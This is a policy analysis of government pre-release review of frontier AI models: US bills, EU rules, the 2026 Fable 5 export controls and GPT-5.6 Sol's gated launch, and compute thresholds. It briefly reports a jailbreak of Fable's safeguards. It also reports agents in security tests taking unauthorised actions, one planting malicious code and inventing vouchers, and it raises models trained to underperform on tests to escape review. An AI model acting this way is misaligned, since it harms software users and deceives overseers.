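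The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On request, a developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights and details of how it was built. A developer that released a model without cooperating would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

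Hawley and Blumenthal's bill makes release depend on cooperating with the programme rather than passing its tests, and it sets no waiting period or deadline for the tests. Read literally, it would let a developer that had supplied everything requested release a model even if the tests had gone badly. It would also let the department keep asking for more material, and a developer that stopped answering would lose the right to release. The senators meant the programme partly to gather evidence for a permanent system that the department would propose to Congress, which may explain why the test results don't directly affect release.

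### Audits, courts and off switches

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) relies mostly on outside reviewers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, a developer of frontier models would have to tell the public about its models, plan for severe risks, report any safety incident and let independent verification organisations review it. Under the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), these organisations would need a licence and would assess a "very large frontier developer" on its safety framework, governance and risk monitoring. None of the duties Saxena lists would make a developer wait for the government before a release.

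The main dispute over the bill is about whether it should, as introduced, stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The post also criticises the bill for dropping whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. This is a serious gap because the bill relies on incident reports, and employees are often the first to learn that a company has kept quiet about something.

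Trahan has since proposed changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, according to a summary she released on 19 November, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal law does. A week later, she had not published the new bill text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

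Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted legislation under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) addresses models after release. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

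The bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A wholly new system released in June 2027 would have no earnings from 2026, so the bill would not cover it until at least 2028. The bill therefore cannot replace a review before release, when officials know least about a model. It also could do little about published weights.

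### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Silence" means that the authority has done nothing by the planned release date.

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Timing | Effect of silence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Cyber ability, judged by classified tests | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | Release allowed | None |
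| California SB 53 | Binding | 10^26 FLOP | Public report by release | Release allowed | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP and a large developer | Public report by release | Release allowed | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code voluntary | 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of the trigger; report by release | Release allowed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
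| China's interim measures | Binding | Public service that can influence opinion | Assessment and filing before launch | Developer waits | Correction or suspension |
| American AI Security Act | Proposed | Models covered by Commerce regulations | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Release allowed | Release depends on NSA recommendations |
| Warner bill | Proposed | High performance at dangerous tasks | Access 21 days before release | Release allowed | At least $100,000 a day |
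| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposed | 10^26 FLOP | Cooperation before release, no fixed period | Release allowed if the developer has cooperated | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Developers of frontier models | Public information and outside reviews | No government review | Licensed outside reviewers |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum is $300 million. The Warner and Hawley-Blumenthal bills specify minimum daily penalties, whereas the HSR Act sets a maximum of $53,088 a day. The oil companies that broke that Act paid well below the maximum.

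None of the American bills had become law by December. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December on a larger package that could include it. Lieu also wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends.

Democrats won both chambers in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but adds that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Trump's order rejects "overly burdensome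 regulation" of AI, so a compulsory review is more likely to become law in the next two years if its supporters can persuade him to sign it.

### One model, three calendars

Suppose Rowan, an American developer, has a model ready for release on Tuesday 1 June 2027. Rowan trained the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to sell access in the United States and Europe. The NSA's tests place the model in the covered category. Suppose also that Congress has passed the Gottheimer-Lawler bill unchanged and that Commerce's regulations are already in force, which would be very quick.

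The table uses calendar days, counted as under the HSR Act, so day one is the day after Rowan gives the NSA access. For simplicity, it leaves out the HSR rule that moves a weekend deadline to the next business day.

| Rule and what happens | Earliest release |
|---|---|
| Order: Rowan declines to take part | 1 June |
| Order: Rowan gives access from 1 to 30 June | 1 July to trusted partners, then to the public when Rowan chooses |
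| Bill: the NSA finishes on day 30 and recommends nothing | 2 July |
| Bill: the NSA extends its review but doesn't finish | 1 August |
| Bill: the NSA finishes on day 60 and recommends a change that takes 45 days | 14 September |
| EU Act and code: Rowan sends its report on time | 1 June |

The European date is the simplest. If Rowan realised on 1 March that its training run would pass 10^25 FLOP, it had to notify the Commission by 15 March. By June the Commission has known about the model for 11 weeks, but Rowan doesn't need its consent to launch. Rowan sends the model report on 1 June and launches the same day. If the AI Office lets Rowan send an interim report first, the full report is due by 22 June.

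Under the order, Rowan could avoid the delay by starting early. The framework covers models under development, so Rowan could give the government access on 2 May, while its own staff were still testing, and give trusted partners access on 1 June. The government would see a slightly different model from the one Rowan released. Whether that matters depends on how much Rowan changes the model in the last month.

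The same question is harder to answer under the bill. If Commerce accepted a nearly finished model for review, the wait could overlap with Rowan's own tests and add little delay. But developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, and the bill requires a review when they deploy a substantially modified model. Commerce would have to decide which late changes restart the 30 days. If almost any change did, Rowan might put off a safety improvement to keep its launch date.

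### How far the bill follows merger law

The early steps of the Gottheimer-Lawler bill are much like those of the HSR Act. Under both, a company reports what it plans to do, waits 30 days, may face one extension and can go ahead if the government runs out of time. The two differ mostly in the later steps.

The bill's extension has a fixed length, unlike a second request, so the NSA would have 60 days in all. In-depth merger investigations now take about nine months on average, but the NSA could start testing as soon as it had access, without waiting for two companies to search their files. Even so, 60 days may be too short for a difficult model. Developers might then agree to wait longer, as merging companies do, if they thought a hurried NSA would make harsher recommendations.

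Reviews would also be more frequent. A company buys a particular competitor only once, but it may upgrade a model several times a year. If Rowan made four substantial modifications in a year and each review took the full 60 days, one of its models would be under review for 240 days of that year. The same staff would also be reviewing upgrades from every other covered developer. A shorter review of what had changed since the last version would reduce their workload, though it could miss the combined effect of several small changes.

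The largest difference comes when the NSA finds a problem. Suppose it recommends that Rowan block the model from writing code that attacks power stations, and Rowan replies that this would also stop engineers from testing their own defences. In a merger, the company could refuse the agency's terms, and the agency would have to persuade a judge to stop the deal. Under the bill, Rowan would generally have to carry out the recommendation before release. Anthropic's draft would leave that decision to a judge.

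The bill's design is therefore closer to the FDA's rule for first trials of a new drug, with the NSA's recommendations in place of a clinical hold. This suits a reviewer that understands the danger better than a court would. A judge may struggle to weigh secret evidence about cyberattacks, and a week of argument in court could be harmful if the model is dangerous. But a mistaken recommendation could delay Rowan for months, without a hearing like the one a merging company gets.

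The deadline would put pressure on the NSA too. If its staff are unsure on day 59, they can let the review lapse and lose their influence over the release, or quickly make a broad recommendation, such as that Rowan sell only to approved customers until it has done more tests. This would take an afternoon to write and could delay a public launch well into the autumn. Frances Kelsey used a similar method to keep thalidomide off the market, and she was right about the drug, but a reviewer who was wrong could have done the same.

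So the bill protects developers from a silent NSA much better than from an overcautious one. Congress could fix this by making recommendations expire after, say, 90 days unless a judge extends them. The NSA could still act quickly on a worrying model, and it would have to defend only the restrictions it wanted to keep.

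## What government reviews of AI models in 2026 showed

President Trump's order of 2 June gave federal agencies until 1 August to design their voluntary review of powerful AI models. Before that deadline, the government intervened in two releases. On 12 June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw a model launched three days earlier. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a government request to offer a new model to a short list of partners before releasing it publicly.

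### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems.

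The US government knew in advance that Anthropic would launch Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says that the company told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody objected.

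However, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust over an earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it, and Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

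The immediate cause of the controls was a report from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

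The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports Anthropic's account that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. During three calls, he argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information, but he would not promise to take the model down. Officials cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as proof of the danger. White House adviser David Sacks later said that Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*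 (2026). Officials wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon, so they may have taken his request for more time as a refusal.

The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

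### What the government knew

The main disagreement was over whether the jailbreak gave users the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said on 12 June that the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, already known flaws. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is more worrying than the first statement suggested. But Anthropic also gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

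Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. It also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, and she thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That comparison is not conclusive, because a capable model with safeguards is only as dangerous as the abilities a jailbreak unlocks.

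Officials still had a reason to act before they were certain. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm, and a serious jailbreak could have helped hackers over the weekend. If the danger was real, waiting for a full study would have been the worse mistake. But 90 minutes is very little time for a company to answer evidence it hasn't seen in writing.

The weeks of testing before the launch seem to have had little influence on the decision. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, says Amazon's warning went to officials who had not taken part in that testing. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

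On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department what tests the directive was based on. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard, when officials first told Anthropic of their concerns, and who could decide to restore access. A published review procedure would have made clear in advance at least who could restore access.

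The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

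In effect, the letter put Anthropic under an approval regime with no deadline. If Commerce did nothing, the models stayed off.

### Eighteen days of talks and tests

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards, so a review that required them would never end.

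More senior people then took over the talks. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it works in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

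On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of institutions at any time. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the institutions on the list. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

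Some published dates are wrong or seem to conflict. Mayer Brown puts the second letter one week after the first, but it came two weeks after. Tech Jacks Solutions says access returned on 18 June, but Anthropic's posts contradict this. Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), counts 18 days to the lifting of the controls, while De Mooy, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), counts 19 days to the return of access.

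In that time, one jailbreak was fixed, and Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for the testers' research. Some of these promises may be more useful than the classifier. But Anthropic made them while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies in a hurry to close a merger face similar pressure to settle.

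### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before the launch, limited the release at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. Park's *The Federal Gate* puts the number of partners at about 20 and quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

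Officials had some reason for caution. Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, on one test of hacking ability. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "Critical" level, at which its internal rules require the strictest precautions.

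OpenAI said the preview would show whether its safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of legitimate work. Outside experts would also keep trying to break those safeguards. A company can learn the same things from an ordinary trial with selected customers. OpenAI's announcement does not describe any test the government would run during the preview, or any result that would end it. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer systems.

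| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When the restriction began | 12 June, three days after launch | 26 June, at launch |
| Form | Licence requirement with penalties | Government request |
| Stated concern | None in the letter; officials cited a jailbreak | None in OpenAI's announcement |
| General access | 1 July | 9 July |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days, or 19 until access returned | 13 days |
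| Use of the time | New classifier, CAISI tests, negotiations | Trial with about 20 partners, further outside testing |

The restriction on Sol did less damage because it came before the public release. Nobody outside the preview had built a product on Sol, whereas Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The changes from the Fable review are better documented, mainly because Anthropic published a record of them.

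### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

A draft of Trump's order would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. Some companies asked for 14 days, and the order Trump signed allows up to 30.

Anthropic's release schedule shows why developers disliked a 90-day review. The company released Mythos Preview in April and its successor on 9 June, about two months later. Under a 90-day review, the government would still have been studying the first model when the second was ready, and the first would have been out of date before most customers could use it.

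The choice between 14 and 30 days is harder to judge. The restriction on Sol would have fitted within 14 days and the 18-day restriction on Fable within 30, but neither was a full review from the start. Anthropic and the government spent much of the Fable restriction on one known jailbreak, in a model that US officials had already helped test for weeks. Finding an unknown problem could take much longer.

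What a review finds could also depend more on who tests the model than on how long they have. Amazon's finding reached the White House two days after Fable's launch. Earlier testers either had not found that technique or had not thought it important. A 30-day review by one agency might therefore miss something that a dozen companies would find in a week, which is a reason to let trusted outsiders test a model during the waiting period.

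### How long the evaluators had

Developers say much more about how much testing their models received than about how many days outside evaluators had. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, but it does not say how many hours each spent. A thousand hours could mean 25 people working for a week or one person working for six months.

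In its launch announcement of 9 June, Anthropic said that outside researchers, who could earn rewards for success, had spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said that AISI had made progress towards one in a "brief initial testing window". Three days later, in its statement on the directive, the company said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, but did not mention AISI's progress. The two statements can both be true, but if a skilled team was making progress when its time ran out, the absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

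OpenAI's announcement is no more specific about outside evaluators and doesn't say how long CAISI had with Sol. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards and used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100s, a common AI chip, to run automated attacks.

Developers can also reduce the access they give government reviewers. Anthropic kept a later model, released in September, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In earlier tests, AISI had given AI agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and the agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic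 accepted that its model's behaviour and failures in security controls had contributed to the incidents, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations.

A developer has good reason to pause tests that could harm third parties. But the pause reduced access for people outside the company who might have found the next problem. Because the system was voluntary, they could do nothing about it.

### A deadline is only as strong as the evaluator

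OpenAI proposed a different system in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She warned that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

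CAISI has a budget of $15 million. Sexton calls this too little for systematic assessments and says observers across the political spectrum agree that the agency is understaffed. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, as the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has proposed.

Khan counts about five frontier developers in the United States. If each submitted four new or substantially changed models a year, CAISI would have about 20 reviews to do. Its current budget would allow $750,000 for each if it did nothing else, while a $100 million budget would allow $5 million. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6 alone would have cost about $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour. CAISI wouldn't need to repeat all of that work, but it would also have to pay experts in cyberattacks and biological weapons, whom technology companies also want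 to hire.

Developers could lend CAISI the computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do. That would help in the short run, but the agency would then depend on the companies it was judging.

Some of the necessary tests don't exist, so money alone would not solve everything. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI assess whether people could lose control of a model and how much AI systems are speeding up their own development, but Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure either. The blueprint would have CAISI work out the methods later with the developers. Khan also notes that the blueprint would override state safety laws, and that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, neither state nor federal rules would work in the meantime.

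Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its own framework, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A finished evaluation would have more force than under OpenAI's plan, but an agency that had not completed its tests would still have little basis for blocking a release.

### Should the review be mandatory?

Sexton argues that Congress should require every frontier model to pass an independent review before its release in the United States. Companies already have to satisfy safety rules before they sell cars or medicines, and under a voluntary system a developer can withdraw at any time. He would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first, and he wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Representative Gottheimer sees the limits of private testers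 as a further reason to require a government review.

The White House prefers a voluntary system, and informal arrangements can move quickly. A Commerce spokesman defended the handling of Fable by pointing out that the government had addressed its concerns about Mythos in "just two weeks". Doing so took daily talks and the attention of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could hardly do the same for 20 models a year.

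The events of June also make it hard to call the current system voluntary. OpenAI agreed to restrict Sol two weeks after the government forced its competitor's best model off the market. One person familiar with the Fable decision told Axios that it had created a "de-facto licensing regime". De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because they expect resisting to be worse for them. Sexton says the White House already has a standing veto over releases. If they are right, the government already compels developers, and a law would mainly make that compulsion more predictable by setting known rules.

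Opponents can reply that a law would make the veto permanent. The Cato Institute fears that officials would use such a power for political ends, and Sexton concedes that a future administration could block models for reasons unrelated to safety. This fear is plausible. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The government then suspended Fable without a written explanation, so outsiders could not rule out that it was acting on a grudge.

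Some evidence counts against that reading. The government also restricted Sol, although Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit in June. An official had said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and Sol roughly matched an earlier Mythos model on one test. Still, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order afterwards. Two cases are too few, and these two are too different, to show whether politics explains how the government treated each company.

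Sexton also considers giving the job to licensed private auditors, which might limit politicians' influence. But the developers would pay these auditors and could look for lenient ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditors would report imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, so a political appointee would still make the final decision. The Act would not require anyone to decide before release whether a model was safe enough.

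Cost is another objection, especially for small developers. A company with billions in revenue can assign a team to answer the government's questions and survive a month's delay, but a start-up about to launch its first frontier model may be running out of cash. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Supporters reply that a high enough threshold would exempt almost all small companies, but it wouldn't help the one that might grow into a sixth competitor. Khan rightly says that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for the evaluation.

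Some security experts add that government licensing would hold back American companies while foreign developers carried on. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care what the United States allows companies to export. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do what Fable had done after the jailbreak, which supports his point in this case. The point is weaker for a model well ahead of all others, because criminals could not switch to one as capable.

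Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for mandatory federal rules. Even in its statement objecting to the directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process based on technical facts. The companies' support weakens the claim that mandatory review would be unworkable for the developers that would go through it most often. It doesn't prove that the rules would be good for everyone, because large developers can afford to comply more easily than smaller competitors.

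### Secret models and secret criteria

A developer that submits a model for review reveals two valuable secrets. The first is what it plans to release and when. A competitor that learned the date could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices the week before, and traders could profit from the information once the developer's shares were publicly traded. Takeover bidders worry about early disclosure for much the same reason.

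The other secret is the model itself. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training competing models on its answers. It blocks requests that look like part of such an attempt, but a government tester may need a version with its safeguards turned off. Each additional place where the model is stored or can be used freely is another target for thieves.

Companies therefore need to trust the government to keep reviews confidential, but in June reporters obtained both of Lutnick's letters to Anthropic, the second on the day he sent it. Nobody has shown which side leaked them. Still, AI developers had no protection that month comparable to that of merging companies, which can expect the FTC not to confirm even that their filings exist.

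The government has reasons to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train a model to do badly on those tasks and escape review, and criminals would learn which techniques worried the NSA most. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects to keeping the rules themselves secret, which the White House said in August it would do.

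De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government published the key lengths and processing speeds that brought a product under the rules, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the AI abilities that trigger a review, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. Developers could then predict whether a model would need a review before they finished training it. De Mooy would combine this with a measure of computing power, which is easy to check but is a poor indicator of what a model can do.

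She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. She thinks companies should get a written explanation of any restriction, with secret details removed, and a chance to appeal. She is especially critical of the access lists, which allowed about 100 organisations to use the restricted models, with no published criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list could use a restricted model to look for flaws in its software, while a smaller bank could not get the model and had no way to apply for it.

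De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She proposes that the government at least publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The FTC and the Justice Department already publish yearly counts of merger filings, second requests and challenges without revealing what any company submitted. Similar figures for AI models would show Congress whether the reviewers were keeping up, without helping hackers.

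## Notice before AI training and internal use

In June 2026 the US government stepped in when one model was already on sale and another was ready to launch. By then both developers had finished training and could use the models in their own work. A law could require earlier notice, which would give the authority more chances to prevent harm but less evidence to act on.

### Six points at which notice could fall due

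| Step | What the authority could learn | What it could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | The planned computing power, the site's security, and the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do | The whole run |
| Crossing a computing threshold | That a large model is partly trained, and how early versions do on tests | The rest of the run |
| First internal use | What the nearly finished model can do, and what work the developer plans to give it | Use by the developer's staff and automated systems |
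| Limited release | How well the safeguards work, and who the first customers are | Those customers' access, and any wider release |
| Public release | What the first customers found | The launch and, later, the service itself |
| Publication of weights | How easily other people could remove the safeguards | Publication, but nothing afterwards |

An authority that stops a training run at the planning stage prevents the model from existing, but it has to rely on a forecast. If it waits a few months, it can test the model itself, but by then the developer has paid for the training and a thief could copy the weights.

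These steps don't always happen one after another. A developer's staff may start using an early version of a model while training continues, and publishing the weights on launch day combines the last two steps.

### How quickly a run passes the threshold

Suppose Rowan, the developer from the earlier example, starts training its next model at midnight on 1 September 2027. It has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Rowan gets 40% of that speed from them, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The cluster's useful speed is therefore:

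100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second

At that speed, Rowan reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If Rowan plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP in all, it passes the EU's threshold late on 3 September and California's late on 29 September, and finishes on 28 October.

These dates depend heavily on how much of its chips' peak performance Rowan achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual range at 20 to 60%. The same cluster would take 58 days to reach 10^26 operations at 20% and 19 days at 60%.

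If the EU's two-week limit for notice ran only from the crossing, Rowan could wait until 17 September. By then it would have used 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the threshold. The limit therefore also runs from the day the developer knows that it will cross the line, and a developer can know this before it switches on a single chip. It has to reserve the chips in advance, and it can estimate the total from the model's design:

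training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to adjust the weights based on the error. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

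Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should make this estimate before the main training run starts. The notice has to give the figure and explain how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Erben and colleagues think developers are usually certain enough one to three weeks before the main run. If Rowan is certain on 11 August, it must notify the Commission by 25 August, a week before training begins. If it is certain only on 25 August, the deadline is 8 September, when training has already used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. They recommend a first notice when the developer commits its chips, typically three to four weeks before training, and further reports when training ends and when the model is final. Their timing estimates rest partly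 on informal conversations with employees, because companies publish little about how they plan training runs.

### What computing power still reveals

A threshold based on computing power is useful only if the models above it are the ones worth examining. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which those trained with more computing power were generally better at predicting the next token. Computing power is less closely linked to performance on practical tests, and it is a poor guide to how well a model will do any single task. This is a serious limitation for an authority that mainly wants to know about one ability, such as hacking.

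Developers also keep finding ways to get better performance from smaller models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters scored higher on a widely used test of knowledge.

The way developers use computing power has also changed. Most of it used to go into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but developers now get large improvements from later training and from letting a model work on a question for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited reports that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs, and warned that laws built around scale could miss the most capable models. He acknowledged that experts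 disagreed about whether pretraining had reached its limits. The EU's total includes later training, which addresses part of his concern, but it doesn't include the computing power a model uses to answer customers' questions.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The computing power used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that only the leading developers could reach soon covers many others. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

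Computing power is a good way to find the companies running very large projects, but it doesn't reliably show which of their models are more dangerous. It may still be good enough for notice before training, because there is no model to test yet. Before a release, an authority can look at test results, so it has much less reason to rely on computing power.

### The American reporting duty of 2023

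The United States briefly required reports on training. In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect them from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The companies had to describe how they protected the training and the weights from theft, and give the results of their safety tests. Commerce later proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and let officials ask follow-up questions (Pistillo and Stix, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, 2024).

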